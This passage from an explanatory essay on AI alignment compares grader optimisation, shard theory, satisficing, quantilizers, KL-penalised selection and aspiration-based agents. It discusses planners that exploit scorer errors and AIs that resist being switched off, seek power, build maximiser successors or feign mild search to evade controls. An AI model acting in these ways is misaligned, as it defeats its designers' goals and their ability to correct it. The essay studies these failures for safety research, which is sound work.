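Turner also appeals to the *Non-adversarial principle*, an entry in Arbital's online encyclopedia of alignment ideas, which holds that designers should never run a computation that is trying to hurt or outwit them. If they want to keep an AI off the internet, they should first try to build one that would not use it, and only then consider disconnecting the cable. Otherwise their safety depends on the AI failing to find an escape route, and it may consider routes they never imagined. Barriers are still worth having as a fallback, like the containment shell of a nuclear plant. A grader optimiser breaks the principle by design, since the actor tries to fool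 the grader while the grader tries to avoid being fooled.

The entry calls implementing the principle a major open problem. A sufficiently clever general search for ways to fetch coffee will also look for ways to avoid being switched off, because a machine that is off can't fetch coffee. The same is true of an agent that really wants diamonds. The principle is therefore a reason to avoid grader optimisation, but it doesn't show that Turner's alternative would satisfy it.

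### Having fun and finding the most fun-seeming plan

Turner does not object to rating plans, which people do all the time. Someone who wants to have fun in their free time may think of five possible evenings and choose the one that sounds best. Someone else might aim to find the plan that seems the most fun, whether or not any fun follows. If the plan that sounded best would actually lead to a dull evening, the first person would reject it on realising this. The second would gladly accept it even knowing the evening would be dull, because it gets the highest rating.

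A longer parable makes the same point. A mother wants her son to work hard and behave well. In one version he comes to care about those things, and in the other about how his mental model of his mother would rate his plans. He studies in both versions at first, but then the boy who cares about ratings notices that his mother has a crush on his gym teacher, and that plans which keep him near the teacher score slightly higher. Much later he discovers that scribbling certain symbols on a blackboard and tilting his head at 63 degrees makes the model return ten million instead of the usual 8 or 9. The boy who cares about work has no reason to look for such a trick, because it gets no work done.

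One reader thought Turner was conflating two ideas, because "the agent does whatever its inner evaluation rates highest" can describe either how a mind works or what it wants. It is almost a tautology as an account of how people work, since people do what they feel motivated to do, but as an account of what they want it fits only a kind of hedonist who arranges life around feeling good about his own thoughts. Turner replied that he found nothing to disagree with.

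So both boys may have a scorer, but one boy's scorer rates the work he expects to do, while the other's rates the grade he expects to get. An agent whose scorer rates the right thing can still go wrong if it searches exhaustively. An exact maximiser whose scorer estimates the number of real diamonds will still choose a plan like C in the earlier example if the scorer badly overrates it. Turner therefore also has to explain why a well-motivated agent would not search exhaustively.

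### The question an argmax program never asks

Charles Foster, who gave Turner feedback on the essays, offered an illustration. When a program halts unexpectedly, it can print a stack trace, a list showing which function had called which. Foster imagined interrupting an argmax agent in the middle of a decision:

1. The main program calls on the agent to deliberate.
2. The deliberation function lists every plan the agent can generate and hands the list to argmax.
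3. Argmax goes through the list, including the plans that fool the grader, and applies the grader to each.
4. The grader starts to predict what the current plan would lead to, and the interruption comes.

At every level, the agent works out what would happen if it carried out a particular plan, but never what would happen if it chose plans by a particular method. If it considered the method of searching every plan, it would conclude that the search tends to return a plan that fools its grader and would probably do little for its goals. It would then choose a different method.

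Vivek Hebbar, another reader, put this more formally. Suppose the agent's evaluator approximates some ideal utility function, and the agent uses it to rate the plan "run argmax on this evaluator". The evaluator can take into account that it must have blind spots, even if it can't locate them, so it rates that plan poorly. Turner accepts the conclusion but doubts that people have an ideal utility function in the background.

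A variation on plan C shows how the question about methods changes the decision. Suppose there are a hundred plans. Ninety-nine have true values spread evenly between 0 and 10 and accurate scores. The last has a true value of −50 and the highest score of all. If the agent draws k plans at random and takes the one with the top score, its average result is roughly

−50 × k/100 + (1 − k/100) × 10k/(k+1)

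The result is about 4.5 if the agent checks one plan, 5.8 if it checks three, 3.2 for ten, and −50 for all hundred. An agent that knew this would stop after three plans, even though checking another takes no effort.

But the calculation depends on the agent's knowledge of its own faults. If it believes there is only a 1% chance that the list contains a trap, it will look at about forty plans, and its average result will be about −14. Turner makes a similar point against a standard remedy for the optimizer's curse, lowering very high estimates using prior beliefs about how reliable they are. He quotes a warning that a wide search will find the flaws in those beliefs too. His own agent also relies on beliefs about its reliability, but it uses them to keep the search narrow, which makes the search less likely to find their flaws.

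Rohin Shah objected that the missing question helps only if the agent can regard its grader as mistaken. An agent whose sole standard is the grade will predict that argmax leads to a very high grade, and will go ahead. Foster agreed that he had claimed too much. He had been picturing a grader that predicts a plan's consequences and then scores them, so that the agent could doubt the predictions but not the scores. Reflection may correct the error if the agent overrates plan C because its world model is wrong. But an agent that overrates C because it prefers what C leads to has made no mistake by its own standards, and only its designers have reason to object.

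### Would an agent that gave up argmax lose to one that kept it?

Wei Dai's best-known objection is that an AI that neither maximises nor comes as close to it as possible will lose a fair fight against another group's AI that does. His example is economic competition between AIs that start with equal abilities and resources. He would therefore prefer a form of alignment that did not require giving up argmax.

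Turner replied that this gets things backwards, because argmax makes the agent waste effort defending its evaluation against its own search. To maximise safely over all plans, a person would have to consider the most manipulative ideas possible without overrating any of them. It takes less effort to avoid such ideas and decide with some care what to think about next.

No physical agent can examine every plan, so the comparison is between two partial searches. Russell and Subramanian's standard of bounded optimality gives Turner some support, because the best program for a given computer puts its effort where it is worthwhile. But that program may still search very widely. When a plan can be checked reliably, as a mathematical proof can, the top-scoring plan usually deserves its score, and Dai's maximiser should do better. Turner's reply is strongest when the score is a learned estimate of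 something hard to measure, because a wider search may then defeat the agent's own purpose.

Even there, an AI that defeats its own purpose would not necessarily lose the competition. It might badly misjudge what its owners want but judge money and computing power quite accurately, and those decide an economic contest. Turner gives a good reason for a wise agent not to run argmax, but this does not guarantee that wise agents will beat reckless ones.

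### Is it still maximising over a smaller set?

Dai then asked whether Turner's agent would simply be taking the argmax over the plans it had left open. Formally it would, but another reader noted that any behaviour is the argmax of a function that gives 1 to what the system does and 0 to everything else. The important difference is whether the process seeks out errors in the scorer.

Turner says that he usually considers three plans at most, and that habit and learned judgement mostly determine his choice by supplying those three. Shah had made much the same point about retargeting. An example from the discussion shows how much the source of the proposals matters. A language model asked for a 600-token essay praising a company (a token is a word or part of one) will probably produce a reasonable essay if it writes normally. One commenter predicted that a search through all texts of that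 length for the one with the best score would tend to return the word "good" 600 times. Softmax and quantilizers, which make the choice partly random, also keep a planner closer to its usual proposals.

Turner sketched a program for an agent that values diamonds. It starts with an empty plan, samples five possible changes, keeps one that raises the plan's rating for diamonds, and repeats until it finds no improvement. This is hill climbing on a learned scorer, so with enough rounds it could drift towards overrated plans, as the cross-entropy method does. Any protection against this has to come from the part that suggests the changes and from the agent's predictions about its own thinking. Turner says little about how either would work, but calls the sketch preliminary and says it leaves a lot out.

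He also agrees that a well-motivated agent can fool itself by accident. In one reader's example, the boy who values hard work reads some popular neuroscience, decides that surgery would make him less easily distracted, and asks a friend to operate on his brain. Turner responds that the boy, unlike a grader optimiser, isn't looking for plans that fool him.

Dai was not reassured, because people often fall for scams, cults and crazy ideologies without looking for them. Turner replied that in most of these cases someone else is trying to deceive the victim. Dai thought that many bad ideologies came from people sincerely trying to answer hard questions, and Turner said this made him think dangerous thoughts were more common than he had assumed. Dai's larger worry is that an AI as competent as a whole society would have to search as much as one, and societies often hit on dangerous ideas. Turner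 is surely right that an agent trying to avoid traps is safer than one trying to find them, but that doesn't tell us how safe the careful agent would be after considering billions of plans.

### Values formed by training

Turner's alternative is shard theory, which he developed with Quintin Pope. A shard is an influence on decisions that becomes active in certain situations. According to *shard theory*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, reinforcement strengthens the circuits behind a shard that leads to reward, so the shard is more likely to become active again in similar situations. Turner's example is a liking for candy. One part of the shard makes a person reach for candy they can see, another makes them plan to get some when they are hungry, and a third makes their mouth water at the word "candy". If the third part disappeared, they would still like candy.

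On this account, a person may have no internal number that represents candy and could be maximised. The input that most strongly activated the candy circuits would probably be some bizarre stimulus, not a life with plenty of candy. Turner's central claim is that values guide a search but are not the quantity it maximises, so they do not have to be accurate for every conceivable plan.

In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, Turner traces the usual view that agents should maximise an evaluation to one mistaken inference. An agent must somehow rate plans to choose one that makes diamonds, but it does not follow that the agent should aim at high ratings. He compares the loss function, the measure of error that training reduces, to a chisel, which need not look like the statue. He cites people as a precedent, because they are the only known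 minds with human values and, in his view, did not get those values by faithfully adopting a grading procedure.

Turner's *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* gives a concrete training story. The designers start with a network that has learned to predict and imitate, and reward it for reaching diamonds in increasingly hard tasks, from walking up to a diamond to winning simulated chess games and solving real mazes. Turner hopes to get an agent with a strong diamond shard among several others. He is not trying to get a pure diamond maximiser, which he thinks would be extremely hard to make.

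Shah's main criticism is that the designers still have to judge the agent's behaviour during training, and their mistakes then become its values. The mother in the parable might accidentally raise a son who values difficulty and signs up for harder and harder courses while his grades fall. Designers who reward an agent for showing the camera a picture of a diamond will teach it to value pictures, which it will then use all its intelligence to pursue. A wrong value can therefore do as much damage as a wrong grade. Shah thinks both designs have the same underlying problem, which is that it is hard to evaluate what an AI does.

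Turner answers that his approach requires much less evaluation. Designers must reward the agent correctly in the situations that actually occur, until it is clever enough to manage its own training, rather than grade every plan a superintelligence could imagine. This reduction is real and is the best argument for his approach, but the argument assumes that the agent can safely take over its own training. Shah doubts this, because many people would probably wreck themselves if they could edit their own brains. He adds that a good grader could also be cautious, for example by rejecting any plan that made the actor smarter without improving the grader.

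In a long exchange with Shah, Foster argued that grader optimisation needs both an actor with the intended motive and a grader that nobody can fool, while Turner's design needs only the motive. By the end he agreed that the advantage was not obvious, though he still thought Turner's design more promising. Shah leaned towards graders for tasks where people do not yet know what they want. A grader can represent uncertainty about whether diamonds or sapphires are better and favour a plan that helps to find out, but designers who instil a value have to choose between them during training.

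Soares disputes the later part of the story. He expects that tasks hard enough to teach an agent to think will also give it many goals unrelated to diamonds, and that nobody can predict which goals will survive once the agent reflects on its conflicts. In the comments on Soares's *Contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*, Turner replies that an agent that mainly wants diamonds will foresee that losing this motive would lead to fewer diamonds, so it will protect the motive. The same argument applies to any other dominant motive, so the outcome depends on which one is dominant when the agent begins to reflect. Another commenter expects the surviving shards to be those closely tied to planning, such as a drive to do science or gain power. He expects weaker shards to become urges that the agent works around, like his own urge to eat ice cream whenever he sees it.

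Shards can also deceive each other. In Turner's example, a person's desire for luxury promotes buying a golden laptop by stressing that the purchase will stimulate the economy, which appeals to the person's altruism. The non-adversarial principle was meant to rule out this kind of internal conflict. Turner expects the conflict to fade as the agent becomes smart enough for its shards to bargain. He also expects many such agents to end up maximising expected utility, though with a utility function they have worked out for their own use.

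Critics say shard theory doesn't explain how a bundle of shards would turn into such an agent. Turner has said that he burned out before getting past the introductory material and moved on to experiments. A later LessWrong discussion, *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?*, includes the judgement that the theory is incomplete rather than wrong, and the worry that its assumptions stop holding as an agent gets smarter.

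## The view that a planner should maximise less hard

Turner hopes that a well-motivated agent will decide not to search too widely. Other researchers would put the restraint into the selection rule, where designers can specify it and prove things about it. They accept that the scorer has faults and build a planner that goes only part of the way towards the top score. In the earlier example, the planner that looked at only two of the three plans did this by accident.

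### Satisficing

The oldest such design is satisficing, which the economist Herbert Simon described in the 1950s. A satisficer sets a threshold and accepts any option that meets it. Someone selling a house might take the first offer of at least £300,000 instead of holding out for the highest.

The threshold sets how much is enough, but it doesn't rule out taking more. In the example, plans A, B and C scored 9, 8 and 12, and C's true value was −50. A threshold of 8 admits all three plans, and a threshold of 10 admits only C. An exact maximiser also counts as a satisficer, because if any option passes the threshold, the highest-scoring one does.

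The threshold also lets the agent hand its task to something more dangerous. An agent that needs £1,000 might build a second agent that makes as much money as possible, since that would almost certainly produce £1,000. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls this an obvious objection to satisficing and presents a design that might avoid it.

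### Quantilizers

The design is the quantilizer, by Jessica Taylor, who was then a researcher at the institute. It needs a scorer, a fraction q, and a base distribution of actions that the designers trust, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. It works as follows:

1. Rank the actions by the scorer's estimate of their expected utility.
2. Keep the highest-ranked actions that together make up a fraction q of the base distribution.
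3. Pick one of these at random, in proportion to its probability in the base distribution.

A program can approximate a quantilizer with q = 0.01 by drawing 1,000 actions from the base distribution and choosing at random among the top ten. A comment on *explained simply quantilizers*, a post on LessWrong, notes that best-of-n is simpler and almost as good. Both this quantilizer and best-of-100 can make an action at most 100 times as likely as it is under the base distribution.

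Taylor's safety guarantee follows from this limit. Let γ(a) be the probability of action a in the base distribution, Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer, and c(a) the harm it does that the scorer overlooks, which is never less than zero. The quantilizer divides the probability of the actions it keeps by q and gives all others zero, so Q(a) is never more than γ(a)/q. Therefore

expected harm = Σ Q(a) × c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ γ(a) × c(a)

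The last sum is the expected harm of drawing an action straight from the base distribution. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer does at most 100 times as much harm on average as the people it imitates. If they cause a certain kind of accident once in a million tasks, the quantilizer causes one at most once in 10,000. This bound holds even if the designers don't know which actions are harmful or why the scores don't reflect the harm.

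Taylor also proved that quantilizing is the best strategy with this guarantee. Suppose the designers know only the average harm of the base distribution. All of that harm might come from the action whose probability the planner has increased most. To guarantee that the expected harm is at most 100 times the base average, the planner must therefore increase no action's probability more than a hundredfold. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 gets the highest expected score under that limit, because it raises the probability of the top-scoring action as far as the limit allows and continues down the ranking until the probabilities add up to 1.

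### Disasters in the base distribution

The guarantee limits harm to a multiple of the average harm from people's own choices, so that average has to be small already. Suppose that people choose plan A half the time, plan B 49.9% of the time and plan C once in a thousand times, and that C does 50 units of harm the scorer overlooks. The average harm is then 0.05. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 chooses from the top-scoring 1%, of which C makes up a tenth and A the rest. Its average harm is 5, which is 100 times as much, and its average true value is 4, compared with 8.9 for people. With q = 0.1 it picks C only once in a hundred times, and its average true value rises to 9.4, which is higher than people's. If people chose C once in a hundred times instead, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 would choose it every time.

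So the base distribution must contain few disasters that the scorer would rank highly. *When to use quantilization* (Carey, 2019) gives a reason to hope for this: people who write a reward function may forget some possible failures, but they should not leave out mistakes they often make themselves. This is plausible for familiar accidents, but less so for harms that nobody connects with the behaviour that causes them.

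The derivation also assumed that the scorer leaves out only harms. If it leaves out benefits too, a quantilizer can discard them. For example, nurses may do much good by talking to patients, but a scorer that counts only the patients seen would rank the talkative nurses last. A quantilizer trained on the nurses' behaviour would copy the silent ones, while an ordinary imitator would keep the average amount of conversation.

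According to MIRI, quantilizers also behave poorly in repeated games, because the limit of 1/q applies to each choice and the factors multiply. Suppose a disaster takes three steps, each of which a person would take once in a thousand times. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 that ranked each step at the top would take each with probability 0.1. It would take all three once in a thousand times, while a person would do so once in a billion times, so the disaster would be a million times as likely. To keep the total factor at 100 over three choices, the quantilizer would have to draw each action from the top 21.5%. Quantilizing whole plans avoids this problem, but there are far too many plans to rank. Vanessa Kosoy has since found an efficient algorithm for a version of the problem in which the unknown cost is a penalty on the reward at each step.

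Retraining has a similar effect. If designers use a quantilizer's actions as the next base distribution, two rounds at q = 0.01 can multiply the expected harm by 10,000. People also have less reason to trust the base distribution after each round, because it increasingly reflects the planner's own selections.

### How much ability a small q buys

A quantilizer with a moderate q is not very powerful. Jeremy Gillen suggests, as a rough intuition, that one with q = 0.001 and a base of human actions would be about as capable as a one-in-a-thousand person. To produce an invention that a person would make once in a billion attempts, a quantilizer needs a q of about one in a billion, and the guarantee then allows up to a billion times the harm of the base.

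One critic rejected quantilizers for this reason. Choosing the top 1% takes log₂(100), or about 6.6 bits of information, so the critic argued that a quantilizer is roughly equivalent to a perfect maximiser whose whole strategy must fit into that many bits. MIRI had already found this old idea of restricting an AI's output unsatisfactory. But the comparison assumes a base distribution that favours short strategies. Another commenter replied that, with human actions as the base, a quantilizer with q = 0.25 is like a superintelligence that sends two bits to an imitation of a person, which then acts. The two bits can only steer the imitation towards things the person might have done anyway. The critic is right that this allows little selection, but it can still be useful for tasks that people sometimes do well.

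### Setting the limit by what is known about the scorer

Taylor left q for the designers to choose. Gillen calculates it from how reliable the scorer is, in a proposal he calls soft optimisation. The planner has a range of guesses about the true objective and a generalisation bound, an upper limit on how wrong the guesses are on average in ordinary situations. Designers can estimate this bound by testing the scorer on rated examples held back from its training.

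A simple version shows how the bound determines q. Suppose the scorer is wrong by ε on average over the base distribution. The average error over the top fraction q can be at most ε/q, by the same argument as for harm. If the scores in the base distribution are spread evenly from 0 to 10, the average score of the top fraction is 10 − 5q, so the designers can count on a true value of at least

10 − 5q − ε/q

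When ε is 0.05, the best choice is q = 0.1, which guarantees 9. Choosing q = 0.01 guarantees only 4.95, the same as copying the base distribution. The planner should search less hard when its scorer is worse. If ε is 0.5, for example, it should draw from the top 32%, which guarantees about 6.8.

Taylor had already proved that a quantilizer is the best rule when the designers have only a bound on the average error. Gillen uses more detailed information and looks for the behaviour with the highest guaranteed value across all true objectives that fit the bound. The result is often a quantilizer, but in some of his examples it also avoids the very highest scores, where the estimates are noisiest.

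Turner and Baker asked what base distribution and threshold a quantilizer should use, and whether any threshold would produce mostly plans that really make diamonds. Gillen answers that the base should imitate people, or at least consist of behaviour whose results people can evaluate, and that uncertainty about the objective determines the threshold. He accepts that a usable bound would be very hard to get with a uniform distribution over all possible plans. He also lists three weaknesses in his proposal. A bound measured in ordinary situations provides little information about situations that never occurred in the data. An accurate bound will strongly limit the planner's abilities until methods for learning human values improve. And a trained planner might only pretend to search softly while pursuing an objective of its own.

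### Penalised maximisation is a form of sampling

Instead of cutting off the distribution, designers can let the planner maximise but charge it for departing from the base distribution. The usual charge is the KL divergence, which for new probabilities P(a) is

KL(P‖γ) = Σ P(a) × log(P(a)/γ(a))

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way to adapt language models to people's preferences, commonly includes this penalty. If s(a) is the score of an action and T is the price of one unit of divergence, the planner chooses P to maximise

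Σ P(a) × s(a) − T × KL(P‖γ)

The solution is the base distribution reweighted by exp(score/T):

P*(a) = γ(a) × exp(s(a)/T)/Z, where Z = Σ γ(a) × exp(s(a)/T)

To see why, rewrite the score as s(a) = T × log(P*(a)/γ(a)) + T × log Z, which is just the definition of P* rearranged. When this goes into the objective, the γ terms cancel and leave

T × log Z − T × KL(P‖P*)

The first term doesn't depend on P. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when P equals P*. The planner therefore does best by drawing its actions from P*, so penalised maximisation is equivalent to sampling from a reweighted distribution. T is the temperature of the softmax rule and of the MPPI controllers described earlier. The formula for P* has the form of a Bayesian update, with the base distribution as the prior and exp(s(a)/T) as the evidence. A quantilizer is also a Bayesian update, but its evidence term is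 either 0 or 1 for each action.

This equivalence holds for distributions, not for single outputs. A planner that searched for the one text that maximises score plus T times log probability would find the most probable text under P*, which can be very different from what P* typically produces. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, but nearly every real sequence has around 60. Similarly, a model may assign a higher probability to the essay that repeats the word "good" 600 times than to any particular sensible essay, even though it almost always writes sensible ones.

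An example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) allows a comparison with quantilizing. A model writes a good answer 49% of the time, a mediocre one 49% of the time, and one that tricks the scorer 2% of the time. In that order, the answers' true acceptabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and their scores are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The table gives the results for several selection rules.

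| Rule | Good answer | Mediocre answer | Trick | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.74 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.5 | 96% | 0% | 4% | 0.88 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.2 | 90% | 0% | 10% | 0.85 |
| KL penalty, T = 0.02 | 90% | 0.1% | 10% | 0.85 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.02 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.40 |
| KL penalty, T = 0.002 | 0.1% | 0% | 99.9% | 0.40 |

The gentle versions of both rules do better than the base model, and the hard versions do worse. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove a general version of the first result for the KL penalty. They study scorers that carry limited information about what the designers want, and show that under certain conditions a sufficiently capable maximiser of such a scorer does worse than an agent that knows nothing. But however small the amount of information, some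 scorer with no more than that amount beats the ignorant agent if the search is gentle enough. This result, which they call Goldilocks' Law, requires only that some of the best uninformed policies turn out better than others. The theorem establishes that a suitable scorer and search strength exist, but does not provide a way to find them or an estimate of the gain.

A gentle search doesn't help if the scorer's mistake lies close to the base distribution. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) calculates the effect of optimisation on a small set of outputs whose average true reward starts at 0.31. When a planner under this kind of penalty used one flawed scorer, the true reward rose to 0.67, then fell to 0.40 as the penalty weakened. With another flawed scorer, the true reward fell from the start. A different method, which strictly limited how far it could change the outputs,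 exploited the same error and ended with a true reward of 0.04, while the scorer's estimate was 0.87.

Recent work on language models uses limits of this kind. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) studies systems that discard answers a learned safety filter rejects and then select from the rest by score. The filter wrongly accepts some unsafe answers, and errors in the scorer affect whether one of them is selected. The paper's method limits how much selection can increase the probability of any answer that passed the filter. However, the filter also increases that probability. If it accepts a tenth of all answers, every unsafe answer that gets through becomes ten times as likely before selection begins, so a hundredfold limit on selection allows a thousandfold increase overall.

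### Distribution matching

The neuroscientist and AI researcher Beren Millidge proposes that agents should aim at a spread of outcomes instead of the best one. His method, distribution matching, turns a reward function into a desired probability distribution over states of the world, with more probability for states with more reward. The agent then acts so that the future it predicts is as close as possible to this distribution. If r(x) is the reward of state x and the desired probability is proportional to exp(r(x)), one common measure of the mismatch is smallest when

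expected reward + entropy of the predicted states

is largest. Entropy measures how evenly the probabilities are spread. An agent of this kind keeps many acceptable outcomes open, whereas argmax settles on the one with the highest reward, which is often there because of an error. Suppose ten good states have a reward of 5 and the scorer gives one bad state a 6. An exact maximiser always goes for the bad state, but distribution matching gives it a probability of only 21%.

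This is the KL penalty again, with a uniform distribution over states as the base. The uniform base is a weakness. If we add 10,000 worthless states with a reward of 0 to the example, each gets little probability, but together they get 84%. Millidge argues that many catastrophes, such as a universe full of paperclips, are very uniform and so have low entropy. That is true of paperclips, but there are far more ways to disarrange the world than to keep it as people like it, and the entropy term favours outcomes that can happen in many ways. A lower temperature would reduce the share of the worthless states, but would also move the agent back towards argmax.

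### Aiming at a target value

The mathematician Jobst Heitzig and his colleagues want to design agents that don't treat more of any quantity as always better. In their SatisfIA project, an agent gets a target, called an aspiration, and tries to make the expected total of some measurable quantity equal to it. A satisficer told to get at least 20 apples might buy every apple in the city, but an agent aiming for an expected total of 20 would miss its target by doing so.

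In the project's basic algorithm, the agent uses its world model to calculate the lowest and highest expected totals it could reach after each possible action. It then picks one action that would bring it to or above the target and another that would bring it to or below the target, and chooses between them with probabilities that make the average equal the target. After acting, it adjusts the target to its new situation and repeats these steps.

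In one example, a household robot should bring home 2.5 apples on average, and the market sells them in packs of three. If the robot walks, it will certainly reach the market and can buy one or two packs. If it takes the bus, it has a one in three chance of arriving too late and buying nothing. It can hit the target by walking to the market and buying one pack with probability 5/6, and staying at home otherwise. Or it can always take the bus and aim for an average of 3.75 apples if it arrives in time, since 2/3 × 3.75 = 2.5, by buying one pack with probability 3/4 and two packs otherwise. Heitzig and colleagues prove that the algorithm always achieves the target in expectation, provided that the world model is correct and the target is within the possible range.

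A policy can meet a target expected value even when its possible outcomes are terrible. The researchers warn that an agent told to restore the Earth's average temperature could randomise between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. But many policies meet a target, while usually only one or a few reach a maximum, so the researchers want the agent to use this freedom to choose safer policies. It could prefer those with less variable results, or those that change less in the world or are less novel. They hope that such general criteria will make an agent safer without requiring it to understand human values in detail.

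This makes safety depend mostly on the criteria. If the agent searches hard for the policy that looks safest, the safety measure becomes another scorer with its own errors. The project rules out maximising any function of how the world turns out, but allows some optimisation of properties of the agent's policy, such as its randomness. It suggests choosing at random among suitable actions. It also assumes that programmers write the decision procedure themselves and keep it separate from the learned world model, which is not how most current systems work.

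### Correct beliefs about the objective

An agent that knows exactly how unreliable its scorer is needs no artificial restraint. The *AISC team report* (Fischer, Gillen and colleagues, 2023), from AI Safety Camp, a research programme, raises this objection to its own subject. An agent with well-calibrated beliefs about the true objective does best, on average, by maximising expected utility. Doing so already includes the standard correction for the optimizer's curse, because the agent ranks actions by their expected true value given their scores, not by the raw scores.

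The report illustrates this with a scorer that is much noisier for some actions than for others. An extremely high score is more likely to come from a large error than from a good action. Expected true value is highest at moderate scores and falls back towards the average of all actions at very high scores. An exact maximiser of expected true value would therefore pass over the top-scoring action.

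The report replies that no real agent has such beliefs. Working them out takes too much computation, and the best actions tend to be unlike those for which the designers have data, so the agent must rely on its initial assumptions about the scorer's errors. If those assumptions are slightly wrong, a wide search will find their flaws, as in the warning that Turner quoted. Beliefs about how reliable the assumptions are would have the same problem. In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Abram Demski withdraws his earlier claim that Bayesian reasoning solves even the simplest form of the problem. He asks why it would be safe to optimise a mixture of several roughly correct objectives if it is unsafe to optimise one.

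Soft optimisation also depends on assumptions, but they are easier to check. A quantilizer's designers have to know the average harm of ordinary behaviour, which they can measure, while an exact maximiser's designers need correct beliefs about the most extreme actions available, on which there is little data.

### Options far ahead of the rest

In the discussion of Turner's essay, one commenter said that arguments about argmax had little to do with real AI, because predictions about the distant future are so uncertain that an argmax planner would mostly select noise. The commenter expected useful planners to use something like softmax instead. Wei Dai answered that this would make no difference to a powerful AI deciding whether to let people switch it off, because the AI would expect staying on to be vastly better for its goal, and softmax almost always picks an option that is far enough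 ahead. For example, if one of two options leads by 100 points and the temperature is 10, softmax picks it with probability 1/(1 + e^−10), or about 0.99995.

A base distribution changes this calculation but does not remove the problem. Suppose people would choose the leading option once in a billion times. The lead multiplies its odds by e^10, or about 22,000, so its probability becomes about 1 in 45,000. But with a lead of 300 points, the factor is about ten trillion, and the planner takes the option almost every time. The KL penalty limits the average of the logarithms of such increases, not the increases themselves. A chi-squared penalty weights large increases more heavily. A quantilizer uses only the ranking, so with q = 0.01 the option's probability stays at or below one in ten million, however large the lead is.

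The commenter also argued that uncertainty about the distant future makes an agent concentrate on keeping its options open, whatever its exact goal, so small errors in the goal would matter less. He saw this as good news, but many alignment researchers fear an AI that keeps as many options open as it can.

### Power-seeking without exact maximisation

Turner and colleagues had earlier proved that for most reward functions, the optimal behaviour in certain environments is to stay alive and keep options open. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that an agent can have this tendency without being optimal. In its simplest example, Pac-Man can go left and die at once, or go right and end up with either a cherry or an apple. Survival is best in four of the six ways to assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes.

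Counted the same way, survival is also more common than death under many other decision rules. An agent that picks the worst outcome survives in four cases out of six. A Boltzmann agent, which chooses by softmax, also survives most of the time at a temperature of 1. A satisficer that accepts anything worth at least 3 survives for certain in two cases and half the time in the other four, so it is never more likely to die than to survive. The general theorem concerns retargetable decision-makers, whose choices change when someone changes their settings. Suppose that for every setting that makes an agent prefer a small set of outcomes, n rearrangements of that setting make it prefer a larger set, and no rearrangement is counted twice. Then at least n times as many settings make the agent prefer the larger set. An agent that stays alive or gains power can reach more outcomes, so most settings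 make it prefer to do so.

The result undermines the hope that random or moderate choice is enough for safety. But it covers so many decision rules that it can't show how dangerous any one of them is. It applies even to an agent that chooses among the three outcomes at random, which survives two times in three because two of the outcomes involve surviving. The theorem is about the number of possible objectives, and it doesn't show which ones designers would choose or how hard an agent would work to gain power.

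Turner and Tadepalli also prove the tendency for quantilizers, but with a base distribution that gives every outcome the same probability. Taylor's guarantee depends on the base distribution not being uniform. If people seize control of a computer network once in a million tasks, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 and human behaviour as its base does so at most once in 10,000, whatever its objective. Satisficing and plain softmax lack this protection because they have no such base distribution.

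### Agents that remove their own limits

MIRI points out that building a maximiser and handing it the task is an effective way to satisfice, but not necessarily to quantilize. If such delegation is very unlikely under the base distribution, a quantilizer will rarely do it, because the quantilizer's guarantee covers this action like any other.

Quantilizing works less well as building powerful AI becomes ordinary work, because creating a strong optimiser is not a bizarre action for an agent that imitates AI researchers. Gillen concedes that quantilizers may build maximisers as successors or turn themselves into maximisers. He suggests penalising plans that gain much more power than a quantilizer would normally have, an idea based on Turner's earlier work. A commenter replied that some quantilizing agents can be stable and mentioned unpublished work on this by Alex Appel.

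In *Jeremy Gillen's Shortform*, Gillen now thinks he was wrong about a related hope, that language models with only a little additional training would remain safe even when they became superhumanly useful. He argues that a system that can do research beyond human ability must choose actions for the sake of their results, however little training it took to get there. One critic replied that such a system might pursue different goals in different contexts. Gillen considers that unstable. He argues that someone who ignores free money on Tuesdays will regret it on Wednesday and try to change, and that a capable AI would have similar reasons to make its goals consistent. Another critic said that a system able to optimise strongly need not do so in everything it does. The case for mild optimisation depends on this point, but no superhuman research system exists to test it on.

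By April 2025, Jeremy Gillen had concluded in *All of Jeremy Gillen's Comments + Replies* that trying to train AIs that don't reflect on their own goals was not worth pursuing, at least for large-scale thinking. James Lucassen, who was working on a plan to control when an AI steps back to reconsider what it is doing, replied that Gillen's argument would mean more dangerous attempts to catch but would not defeat the plan. He added that the plan would fail if the AI put more and more effort into getting around the controls. A participant in a later discussion recalled expecting soft optimisation to solve the main problems, before understanding how hard it is to stop an agent from changing itself and to make its objective refer to the right thing in the world.

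LessWrong's entry on *Quantilization*, last edited in December 2024, describes quantilizers more as a theoretical tool than as a design anyone could build. The recent papers on language models suggest a more practical use, since a developer does not need a theory of safe superintelligence to limit how far a selection step amplifies any output. Marklund and colleagues list limiting capability as one of two ways to reduce the risk they describe, but note that this also reduces what the system can achieve. They call reducing the risk without that loss an important open problem, and suggest that an agent might do so by continuing to learn people's preferences while it works.

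## The view that trained systems have no separate objective to connect

Retargeting replaces a planner's objective, and quantilizing limits how hard the planner pursues it. Both need an objective that designers can tell apart from the rest of the system, and some researchers doubt that trained systems have one. A network can do well in training without any inner search by going straight from a situation to a good action, as an experienced driver brakes for a cyclist without considering the alternatives. If most of a system's skill works this way, there may be no separate objective to repair or replace, and changing what the system does would mean retraining its responses.

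### Direct and amortised optimisation

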